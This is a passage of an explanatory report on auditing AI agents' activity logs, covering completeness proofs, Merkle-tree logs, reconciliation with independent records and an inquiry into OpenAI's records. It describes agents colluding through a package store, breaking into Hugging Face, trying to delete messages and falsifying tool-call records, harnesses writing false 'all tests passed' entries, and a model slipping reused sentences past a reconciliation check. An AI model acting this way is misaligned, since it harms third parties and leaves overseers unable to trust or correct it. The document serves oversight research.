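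### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that the fifth row is not a weakness of particular products. In the proof's model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it. A record is complete if it holds every event of its kind in the period.

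A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records, that fits these assumptions. An auditor reads some of the records and applies a rule that gives one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never gives "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Write *R*(*w*) for the records the auditor reads in world *w*, and *V* for the rule. Suppose that two worlds leave the same records, but the claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂. The rule depends only on the records, so

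*R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂) implies *V*(*R*(*w*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*w*₂)).

"Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

An auditor who reads only the signed log cannot soundly conclude that a person approved every email the agent sent. Suppose the agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, both with approval, and the log lists both. If the agent also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log, the log would still list only *a* and *b*. The signatures, hash chain and checkpoints depend only on the entries, so they would be the same in both cases and would verify in both.

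A mail gateway's records distinguish the two worlds, since they include *c* only in the second. In Zhao and colleagues' invented case, the gateway lists four emails, but the agent's log contains only three of them, even though it is signed and chained and passes its checks. Comparing two records in both directions is called reconciliation, and here it reveals a discrepancy that no check of the log alone could find.

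It does not explain the discrepancy. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues call the verdict on that email undecidable and recommend that the gateway record which program sent each message.

The claim that a person approved every email is easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved email disproves it, even if many other records are missing, as long as the list of approvals is complete for that period. Supporting it requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email. A deployer with patchy records of its own can therefore still find an error in the provider's log, but it cannot confirm that the log is complete.

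The model assumes, in the audited party's favor, that it cannot invent entries, although a real provider could. Dropping that assumption only adds more possible worlds, so the impossibility result still holds. The assumption that writers are independent is more likely to fail in practice. For example, the records of Microsoft's document store are not independent of Copilot's log in this sense.

The result is also about proof, and a deployer may reasonably accept weaker evidence. If hundreds of test actions all appear in the log, a missing entry becomes less likely, though still possible. Financial auditors handle this kind of doubt by sampling and by deciding how large an error must be to matter. Zhao and colleagues include neither in their model.

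The proof works only if an action missing from the log could have happened without changing the independent records. One way to rule this out is to send every action through a gateway run by someone other than the provider. Another is to make an action fail unless it is in the log, which is how Certificate Transparency protects web browsers.

### Merkle trees and the public log of certificates

To check that a site belongs to a bank, a browser examines the site's certificate, a statement of identity signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority is careless, or a thief steals its key, a criminal can obtain a certificate in the bank's name and impersonate the bank without its knowledge. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs where anyone can look for certificates that should not exist.

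The companies that run these logs could also misbehave, so the design lets readers check them. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains how. The log's operator arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, in which each fingerprint combines the two below it. For the four entries in the law firm's log, the operator first computes *a*₁ = *H*(*e*₁) and so on up to *a*₄, and then

*p* = *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂), *q* = *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄), *T*₄ = *H*(*p*, *q*).

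The top fingerprint, *T*₄, is called the root. The operator signs it and publishes it with the number of entries as a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator supplies *a*₄ and *p*. The reader computes *a*₃ from the entry, combines it with *a*₄ to get *q*, combines *p* with *q*, and checks that the result is *T*₄. The proof needs two fingerprints for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) used a similar tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

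A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose that the law firm's log grows to eight entries, and let *r* be the root of entries 5 to 8. The new root is

*T*₈ = *H*(*T*₄, *r*).

A reader who kept *T*₄ needs only *r* to check that the published *T*₈ contains the original four entries unchanged. The check needs a few more fingerprints when log sizes are not powers of two.

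These savings matter when a browser has to check one certificate among millions. A deployer can usually download its agent's whole log, so a signed hash chain may be enough for its own checks. A Merkle tree would be more useful to an outside party that needs to verify one action quickly, or that should not see the other entries.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest operator can pass both kinds of check by keeping two logs. The operator shows a victim's browser a log that contains the false certificate, and shows the bank and everyone else a log without it. Each log is internally consistent, so the proofs verify for every reader.

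The operator then has to maintain both versions of the log indefinitely, because the victim's browser stores the root it saw and will accept only later logs that extend it. If the victim compares roots with any other reader, two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. The cryptography can detect cheating only if someone examines the log, so Crosby and Wallach require readers to pass the signed roots they receive to auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

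Agent logs are more vulnerable to this trick than certificate logs, because the deployer is often the only outside reader. A provider could show the deployer one version in March and give a court or an insurer another in September. The deployer could expose the switch if it had kept the signed root from March. It could also deposit each root with an outside party upon receiving it. The root is a short fingerprint, so depositing it would not disclose the deployer's documents or emails.

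### Why refusing unlogged certificates makes the log complete

The browser, rather than any of these proofs, requires a certificate to be logged. In 2019 Google Chrome accepted a certificate with enhanced validation, which involves extra checks on the owner, only if it appeared in a known log. An authority could still issue such a certificate in secret, but Chrome would reject it, so nobody could use it to impersonate a bank to Chrome's users.

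If the browser accepted unlogged certificates, a criminal could use a false one and the public log would look the same as if nobody had. Because the browser refuses them, any certificate that works in it must be in the log. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but the browser will reject that certificate.

The guarantee covers only software that performs the check, and it takes effect after a short delay. Operators need time to add entries, so they can first sign a promise to include a certificate within a fixed period, and somebody has to check that they keep it. An entry also does not show that a certificate is legitimate. A false certificate can go unnoticed in the log for weeks if the bank never looks for its own name.

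The public log of web certificates works partly because different organisations do different jobs. A certificate authority issues the certificate, another organisation can run the log, and the browser's maker decides whether to accept the certificate. A hosted AI agent usually has no such division, so the deployer has to look for a point where someone else can refuse the agent's action.

### Agent actions that could fail unless logged

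The law firm could apply the same rule to email. Before sending a message, the harness would add an entry to the log with the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and get an inclusion proof. It would send the proof to the firm's mail gateway with the message. The gateway would check the proof, compare the entry with the message, and refuse to deliver it if either check failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the gateway checks for a matching approval before delivering an email.

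Other actions differ in whether anyone outside the provider is in a position to refuse them:

| Agent's action | Who could refuse it if it is not in the log |
|---|---|
| Sending an email from the deployer's account | Deployer's mail gateway |
| Opening a document on the deployer's file server | The file server |
| Paying an invoice | The bank or payment system |
| Changing the deployer's code or customer database | The system that stores them |
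| Searching the web from the provider's sandbox | Usually nobody; each website would have to cooperate |
| Running a script inside the provider's sandbox | Nobody outside the provider |
| Using a document's contents again in a later prompt | Nobody outside the provider |

The actions near the top change something outside the agent and include many that a client or a court would ask about. Those at the bottom happen entirely on the provider's machines. The file server could withhold a document until the log had an entry for the request, but it could not control what the agent did with the text afterwards.

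A gateway that can refuse an email can also record it, and that record is enough to show that the email went out. If the gateway also requires an entry from the provider before letting the email through, the provider must commit to an account of the instructions and approvals behind it before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. The gateway can check the recipient and the attachment, but not whether that account is true.

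The rule would also stop the agent's emails and payments whenever the log service failed, and a firm under time pressure would be tempted to allow exceptions. Each exception would let the agent act without a log entry. It therefore seems sensible to apply the rule first to actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as payments, and to leave routine file reads to ordinary logging.

### Witnesses and receipts from outside services

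An outside witness that holds checkpoints addresses the case in the fourth row of the earlier table, where the provider rewrites its own log. The choice of witness depends on who might later disagree. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits. If two organisations can agree on a neutral party in advance, a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a blockchain when there is no such agreement.

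A provider and a deployer already have a contract, and the deployer can hold the checkpoints itself, so the blockchain seems unnecessary in most cases. If the deployer might need to convince a third party that it has not tampered with the evidence, the provider's signature on each checkpoint should help.

Witnesses of this kind see only fingerprints of the entries that the provider chooses to send. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the witnesses are the services that an agent calls, so they see the actions themselves. Each service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the result, the time, and fingerprints of what the agent sent and received. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The service gets the owner's encryption key from a signed access token that the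 agent presents. The agent cannot replace the key without invalidating the token's signature.

These receipts would be independent records that the provider could not forge without the services' keys. They would also help with actions that never pass through the deployer's systems, such as a booking on a travel site. But work done without calling a participating service generates no receipts, and a service could conspire with the provider. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. That may be the biggest obstacle, because a deployer can set rules for its own mail gateway but cannot make a travel site adopt a new protocol.

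### Sequence numbers and attested hardware

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture meant to reveal missing log entries. It places recording programs at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. Each program numbers the events on its channel consecutively, chains them and publishes fingerprints to an outside log. If event 43 arrives straight after event 41, the system can immediately raise an alarm that event 42 is missing.

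The numbers help only if the program assigns them before anyone can drop the event. If the harness skips an action and then numbers what is left, the reader sees 41 and 42 with no gap. The reader also sees no gap if the action goes through a channel that no program records. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this and claim completeness only for the channels that their programs cover. They want the deployer to publish a signed list of covered and known uncovered channels before the agent starts work, so that an investigator could at least determine later which evidence never existed.

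They also accept that their design cannot defeat a dishonest recorder when one organisation controls everything, because it can only produce a contradiction between records that different organisations keep. For a fully hosted agent, sequence numbers therefore protect well against lost data and careless deletion, but poorly against a provider that wants to hide something.

HANSARD keeps the recording programs' signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Such hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the code running inside it. If a provider published the source code of its logging program, a deployer could use the attestation to check that this program signed the log, rather than a modified version.

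This would make some kinds of falsification much harder. For example, the provider could not quietly switch to a version that omitted failed tool calls, because the code's fingerprint would change. But the attestation covers only the code in the protected area. The provider could run a second copy of the agent with no logging, or let the harness perform some tool calls by another route, and the attestation would still be valid. Researchers have also found ways to break the protection of such hardware, so an attestation is strong evidence at best.

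Attestation becomes more useful when other systems refuse actions that the attested program has not signed. Suppose the firm's mail gateway accepts only messages signed with a key that exists solely inside the attested logging program. A second copy of the agent could not send email, because it would not have the key. If the program writes a log entry before it signs each message, every email the gateway delivers from the agent should have an entry. The firm would still depend on the hardware and on a correct review of the code, and the guarantee would not cover actions that no gateway controls.

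### Draft standards for agent logs

Several people have submitted proposals for agent logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. One of these, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), specifies a common format with a hash chain and optional signatures. It is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF.

Sharif's first version, from March 2026, did not require the software to write a record before an action. The August version requires one for high-risk systems whenever an action changes something outside the agent or moves money, and a second record of the result afterwards. In it, Sharif also calls an agent's records of itself weaker evidence and recommends a separate recording component for systems at higher trust levels. Every session should end with a record count and a fingerprint of the whole session, which Sharif advises storing elsewhere.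 This serves as a checkpoint if the provider doesn't control the place where it is stored.

However, the recommended separation is only from the agent, so a gateway that the provider owns and operates would qualify. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is plausible for a gateway run by the deployer, but not for one run by a company that could be liable for what the agent did. The format also stores fingerprints of inputs and outputs instead of the text, which protects privacy but means that an investigator who wants to know what an email said needs a copy from somewhere else.

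Other proposals make a similar choice. Figuera, who is promoting a rival design, reviews two further IETF drafts and finds that in one, a proxy signs the records on behalf of whoever operates it, while the other uses a gateway controlled by the agent's operator. An official IETF working group's draft on agent identity and authorisation requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao and colleagues say its minimum list of fields includes the action the agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. They propose that guidance should require each deployment to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

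## An experiment on records that agent software writes about itself

Zhao and colleagues proposed comparing an agent's log with a second record but did not test the idea. Dai and colleagues tested it on several hundred runs of programming agents.

The researchers first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None does, and thirteen have nothing close. The other three (Cline, moatless-tools and DeepSeek's harness) keep a log to which they only add entries. DeepSeek's log also has a checksum, but the harness computes it, so an outsider would still have to trust the harness.

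Language models did most of the auditing. Claude Sonnet 5 had to quote a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no framework that qualified. The two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts on outside checking. They disagreed on aider, which DeepSeek gave partial credit, but human reviewers who rechecked the case agreed with Claude that it deserved none. Two people rechecked a sample of verdicts, none of them on outside checking, and agreed with 26 of 33, slightly below the researchers' 80% standard. The audit leaves out Claude Code, whose source is not public.

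### Harnesses that wrote false or incomplete records

The researchers modified aider, an open-source programming agent, to falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had not written, stating that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. Aider also kept a hash chain over its record and, as expected, the chain verified in all 28 runs.

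Unmodified SWE-agent also lost entries. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of the records it saved lacked tool calls the model had made. The model made 412 calls in those runs, and 37 were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because the model sent several in one reply, the fault described earlier. It had rejected another 14 because they contained a setting that it does not accept and that other models usually leave out. The researchers could not explain the remaining two.

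How often SWE-agent's records mislead seems to depend heavily on the model. An automatic check found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of 28 records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A deployer could therefore test its agent's log thoroughly and still introduce a gap by switching models, even if the harness stays the same. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33 misleading records found among 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses in the study.

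### What people and models noticed in the records

The main experiment used five harnesses (aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems in small artificial code repositories, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs in real software. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit, which gave 140 runs each for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another 84 runs, with GPT-5.5, used only aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent.

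Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records, and human volunteers read samples. Each reader also received the failing test's output from before the run and the code changes at the end, both from outside the harness. The readers had to identify the fault the agent was working on and quote the passages they relied on.

With the records, Claude named the fault in 91% of the first set of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%, while none of them managed more than 17% from the final code alone. But all three overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini put 96% of the passages it quoted in that category, when the true figure was 41%. DeepSeek overstated its figure by 46 percentage points and Claude by 18. Even the true figures overstate how independent the evidence was, because they count tool output that the harness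 had recorded. Only 16 to 22% of the quoted passages came from material the harness had not written.

To test whether readers notice falsification, the researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (such as turning a failed test into a pass) or added one describing something that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Readers in the experiment saw one version at a time.

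| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records overall. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in fifty of Gemini's warnings would be correct, compared with about one in twelve of Claude's. Cruder alterations would presumably be easier to detect.

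The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked only what happened in the falsified aider runs, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14, probably because the sentence mentioned a test run for which the record had no output. Asking directly did not help Claude detect omissions. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 faithful records unfaithful.

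### An independent ledger at two boundaries

The researchers' alternative was an independent record, which they call a ledger. Programs that the harness doesn't control write it at the two points every harness has to use.

A proxy (a program that relays traffic) at the model boundary logged each request to the model and each reply. Another program logged the processes that started and the files that changed at the environment boundary, where the agent acts on the computer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy, so it could not call the model by another route. The ledger was itself a hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

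To reconcile the ledger with the harness's record, software splits each into units, such as one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. Write *L* for the set of units in the ledger and *R* for the set in the harness's record. Then

*L* − *R* = units the harness left out,

*R* − *L* = units the harness invented or rewrote.

If the harness changes "3 tests failed" to "3 tests passed", the new version appears in *R* − *L*, and the original usually appears in *L* − *R*.

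In practice the two sets rarely match perfectly, because harnesses add their own text, such as error messages. Each record format therefore needs a short program to split it into units, and some formats also need a list of exempt entries. The researchers based exemptions on an entry's position and type, never on its wording, because a harness that falsifies records could easily copy exempt wording into a false entry.

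### What reconciliation found

Reconciliation found all 14 omissions and all 14 invented sentences in the 28 falsified aider runs. The researchers then tried it on records they had altered themselves, reading each altered record without using the original.

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with exemptions added after reading |
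| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, Cline and opencode, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column counts records in which the check wrongly reported an invented or rewritten entry. Most of the 37 false alarms in the first row occurred because the harness records the last tool output of a run, but the run ends before that output goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. The researchers had foreseen this for one record format and exempted such entries from the check. They extended the exemption to two more formats only after reading the records, so the later figure of 1 in 115 is hard to trust on its own.

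The second row is better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs. The rules were also strict enough to flag a mismatch in all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task. The check for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent really had lost those calls.

The 52 in the third row includes all 8 omissions in opencode's records. The scoring program that the researchers had prepared found only 3 of these, because it could not properly read that harness's database export. The researchers found all 8 after decoding the export.

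### A harness that lied to the model, and an adversary that knew the rules

If the harness sends the model the same false output that it writes in its own record, a ledger of model traffic will contain the false output too. The researchers created this case with mini-swe-agent by changing a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The environment side of the ledger still had the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a process succeeded or failed. There was a failure to hide in 11 of 14 runs, and the exit code exposed it in all 11. There were no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

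The benefit came from comparing the records mechanically, and simply giving the ledger to a reader was less useful. In two of those runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude reported this correctly both times from the harness's record alone, but reported both faults as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are weak evidence, but across the first set of runs, adding the ledger also changed how often each model named the fault by only about two percentage points.

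Finally, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the matching rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. None of its 65 attempts with new text got past the check, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence did. The check tested only whether a sentence was in the ledger, so after a change broke the tests, a harness could still repeat a true "all tests pass" from early in the run.

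After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter version of the check, in which each ledger entry can account for only one entry in the record, except for some repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline records. The adversary only added entries, so this test does not show how well the check detects omissions hidden by someone who knows its rules.

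### Short tasks and an honest operator

The experiment covered only programming tasks, in runs of seven minutes or less, with five open-source harnesses whose record formats the researchers could study. Anthropic recommends its hosted agents for tasks that take minutes or hours, and longer tasks produce more entries and more chances for a false alarm. A provider's log may also shorten or summarise entries, which makes exact matching harder. Cline does this with long files, so the omission check reported a difference in 6 of Cline's 28 unaltered GPT-5.5 records.

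The experiment also assumes that whoever runs the sandbox and keeps the ledger is honest. A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger to match the harness's record. As a partial check, the researchers compared the ledger with records from OpenAI, which supplied GPT-5.5 but did not run the harnesses. OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs matched the ledger byte for byte. For the later Cline and opencode runs, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

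A deployer cannot count on such copies existing. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, a customer can retrieve a chat response only if storage was turned on in the original request. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI treats storage as off even if the request turns it on. OpenAI's newer Responses interface stores replies by default for at least 30 days, but not for customers with zero data retention.

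### When the provider runs both the harness and the model

A deployer of a fully hosted agent loses most of these protections. The provider runs both the agent software and the model, so the deployer has nowhere to put a proxy between them. The provider's own copy of each model call, if it keeps one, may help reveal a bug in the log. But it doesn't protect against a provider that wants to deceive, a case Dai and colleagues excluded by assuming an honest operator.

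A deployer can recover the environment boundary more easily if it hosts the sandbox. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which a worker program on the deployer's machine runs each tool call and sends back the result. The deployer could record every incoming request and outgoing result, then check these records against the event history that Anthropic keeps. It could also record processes and file changes, as the researchers did.

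Anthropic supplies ready-made workers, so a deployer that wants an independent record should either write its own worker or monitor the machine with separate software. Anthropic advises customers to keep their main access key off that machine because the agent's tool calls could read it. The deployer's record needs similar protection, or the agent might be able to edit it.

Some actions may still bypass the worker. Agents can use outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in a standard format. A session with a self-hosted sandbox can use public MCP servers, and calls to them need not go through the deployer's machine. The deployer can avoid this by offering the tools through its own worker, but it still cannot independently see the prompts that Anthropic's harness gives the model.

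### Reconciling the log with outside systems

When the provider also hosts the sandbox, the deployer has to rely on the effects of the agent's work. The deployer's mail gateway records emails, its code repository records changes to software, and its bank records payments. The method is the same as before, except that *L* holds the agent's actions in one of these systems, and *R* holds the corresponding entries in the provider's log.

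For this to work, the outside system has to record enough detail. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes between recording that an action happened and keeping enough information to reconstruct it. A database log may list every query but omit the search terms and results, so the log can't be used to confirm which customers' data the agent read. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of a good match. An authorisation server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15, and both records have the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. Time and recipient alone might not be enough to match the two records if the agent writes to the same lawyer several times an hour.

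It also helps to give the agent its own account in each system. Otherwise the deployer first has to work out which actions were the agent's. Even then, an unmatched entry can have several explanations:

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway has an email that the provider's log lacks | The log lost or omitted it, the agent used an unlogged route, or someone else used the account | The gateway's record of which program sent it |
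| The provider's log has an email that the gateway lacks | The message failed, it left by another route, the log entry is false, or the gateway lost its record | The recipient's mail system and the gateway's error log |
| Both have the email, but the attachments differ | The log is inaccurate, or other software changed the file on the way | The delivered message |

The outside record can also have gaps. In another of Zhao and colleagues' invented cases, the firm loses an hour of approvals while moving its storage. An email from that hour has no approval on record, but the firm cannot conclude that nobody approved it. Signing the records does not solve this problem because, as Figuera points out, a service that returns ten receipts when twenty exist will pass every signature check on those ten. A deployer should therefore confirm that it has the whole outside record for a period before treating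 a missing entry as evidence.

Deployers can also use outside systems to check some of an agent's claims about its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported sending its changes to a shared code repository, although its log contained no command to do so. The repository would show whether the changes arrived. Another agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed no test run. The deployer could run the tests to see whether the code passes, but that would not show whether the agent had run them.

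### What the check costs and what it misses

The method needs few computing resources. Dai and colleagues' proxy took a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. Their ledger used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked because it kept every rewritten copy of some files, but it needed only 1.08 times as much. A deployer may already have the second record in its mail gateway or code repository, in which case it needs only a way to export and match the entries.

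Investigating mismatches could take much more staff time. A deployer that reconciles 1,000 sessions a month would have about 320 false alarms to investigate at the experiment's first false-alarm rate, 37 in 115, and about nine at a rate of 1 in 115. The researchers found no false alarms in 140 records when they fixed the rules beforehand. If those records are treated as independent samples, that result is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%, or 20 false alarms a month. The rules would also need updating whenever the provider changed its log format.

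A second record can also duplicate confidential material. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed for the comparison and limiting who can see them and for how long. For an email, a fingerprint of the attachment is enough to confirm a match without storing the document again.

Checking only an agent's effects misses much of what it does. In the experiment, 40 to 66% of the steps that readers listed were reading or reasoning, which the environment side of the ledger could not confirm. A deployer that has only email and payment records would see even less. It would also have missed SWE-agent's rejected tool calls, because the harness never carried them out. These gaps could matter a great deal to someone asking what the agent had tried to do, though they matter little if the question is which files changed.

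A dishonest provider would also know roughly which records the deployer holds. It could log every email and payment correctly and falsify only the entries about events inside its own sandbox. Checking the log against outside systems therefore provides good evidence about the entries checked, but a clean result provides little evidence about the rest.

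## The inquiry into OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt read its logs of agents that had broken into another company. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is therefore based on a much closer view of a provider's records than a deployer gets by checking a log against outside systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They began working together to find ways to cheat. They reached the open internet and found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models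 and datasets. About 700 agents then joined an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that they were its own.

OpenAI built these agents, ran them and wrote their logs. It also cooperated with the inquiry, so the case shows what an outsider can learn from a provider's records under fairly favourable conditions.

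### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, though OpenAI had originally planned only the first.

OpenAI set the period the inquiry could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any attempts at concealment. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how training had produced the behaviour.

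The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and relied on data that OpenAI supplied at their request. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers too. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, which came to about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. For instance, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues therefore state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can see where something important is missing, but they have to trust the researchers' judgement of what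 is important.

OpenAI also stated that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not prove there was none. If OpenAI had deposited a checkpoint of its transcripts with an outside party in July, the researchers could have confirmed that the copies they read in August matched the July versions.

The evidence covered a shorter period than the agreed date range. Almost all of it came from 7 July or later, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, and that no critical steps were missing as a result. However, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

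### From 285 selected transcripts to about 1,300

The inquiry had two main sources. The first was a set of transcripts. Each was OpenAI's activity log of one agent's run and included the model's private reasoning. The second was a copy of the message board. Its roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts at first and about 200 more during the first visit. It chose these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a reasonable way for a security team to retrace a break-in, but it tends to return what the team already knows to look for.

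On the second visit, the researchers measured how much was missing from their transcripts, which had been chosen for their relevance to the attack. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

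The researchers had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if their report explained the gap. OpenAI accepted because gathering the data would have taken much longer. On 12 August, after the sampling test, OpenAI invited them back to study a fuller set.

This time, OpenAI searched both models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July and supplied every transcript that contained the message board's address. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones and brought the total to about 1,300. Nobody had to decide which agents mattered, and the researchers could test whether the set contained what this rule should have produced.

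The new rule also changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. By then they had submitted two versions of the report, neither of which included this finding.

### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

To measure how complete the larger set was, the researchers again drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message. The check ran in one direction, from the board to the transcripts.

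The search found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages sampled. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message, directly or through a script, but not the exact action. It found no author for the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the board's messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. A result of 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true figure between about 86% and 97%.

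The two estimates differ because of gaps within the transcripts. Most were missing a small amount of activity. Some stopped before the agent did, and others lost activity when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. These resets also affected the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written, and noted that it did not remember sending them.

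The test is useful because it measures the completeness of the records, which providers usually just assert. But it can detect an omission only if the missing activity included posting a message on the board. If OpenAI had cut a passage of reasoning from a transcript, or if an agent had joined the attack without ever using the board, the researchers could still have traced all 100 messages to their authors. Agents also communicated in other places, though the researchers believe that these carried a small minority of the traffic.

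OpenAI supplied both records, so a dishonest provider could have passed the test by removing the same messages from each. The agents might also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it the day before. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They thought it unlikely that such changes had mattered but could not rule it out.

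A deployer could ask a provider for a similar test after a serious incident. The deployer would draw the sample from its own records, such as those of its mail gateway, so the provider would find it harder to cheat than in a test that relies on two of the provider's records.

### Tool-call records that the agents falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had deliberately falsified records of their tool calls. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", and there was no pause.

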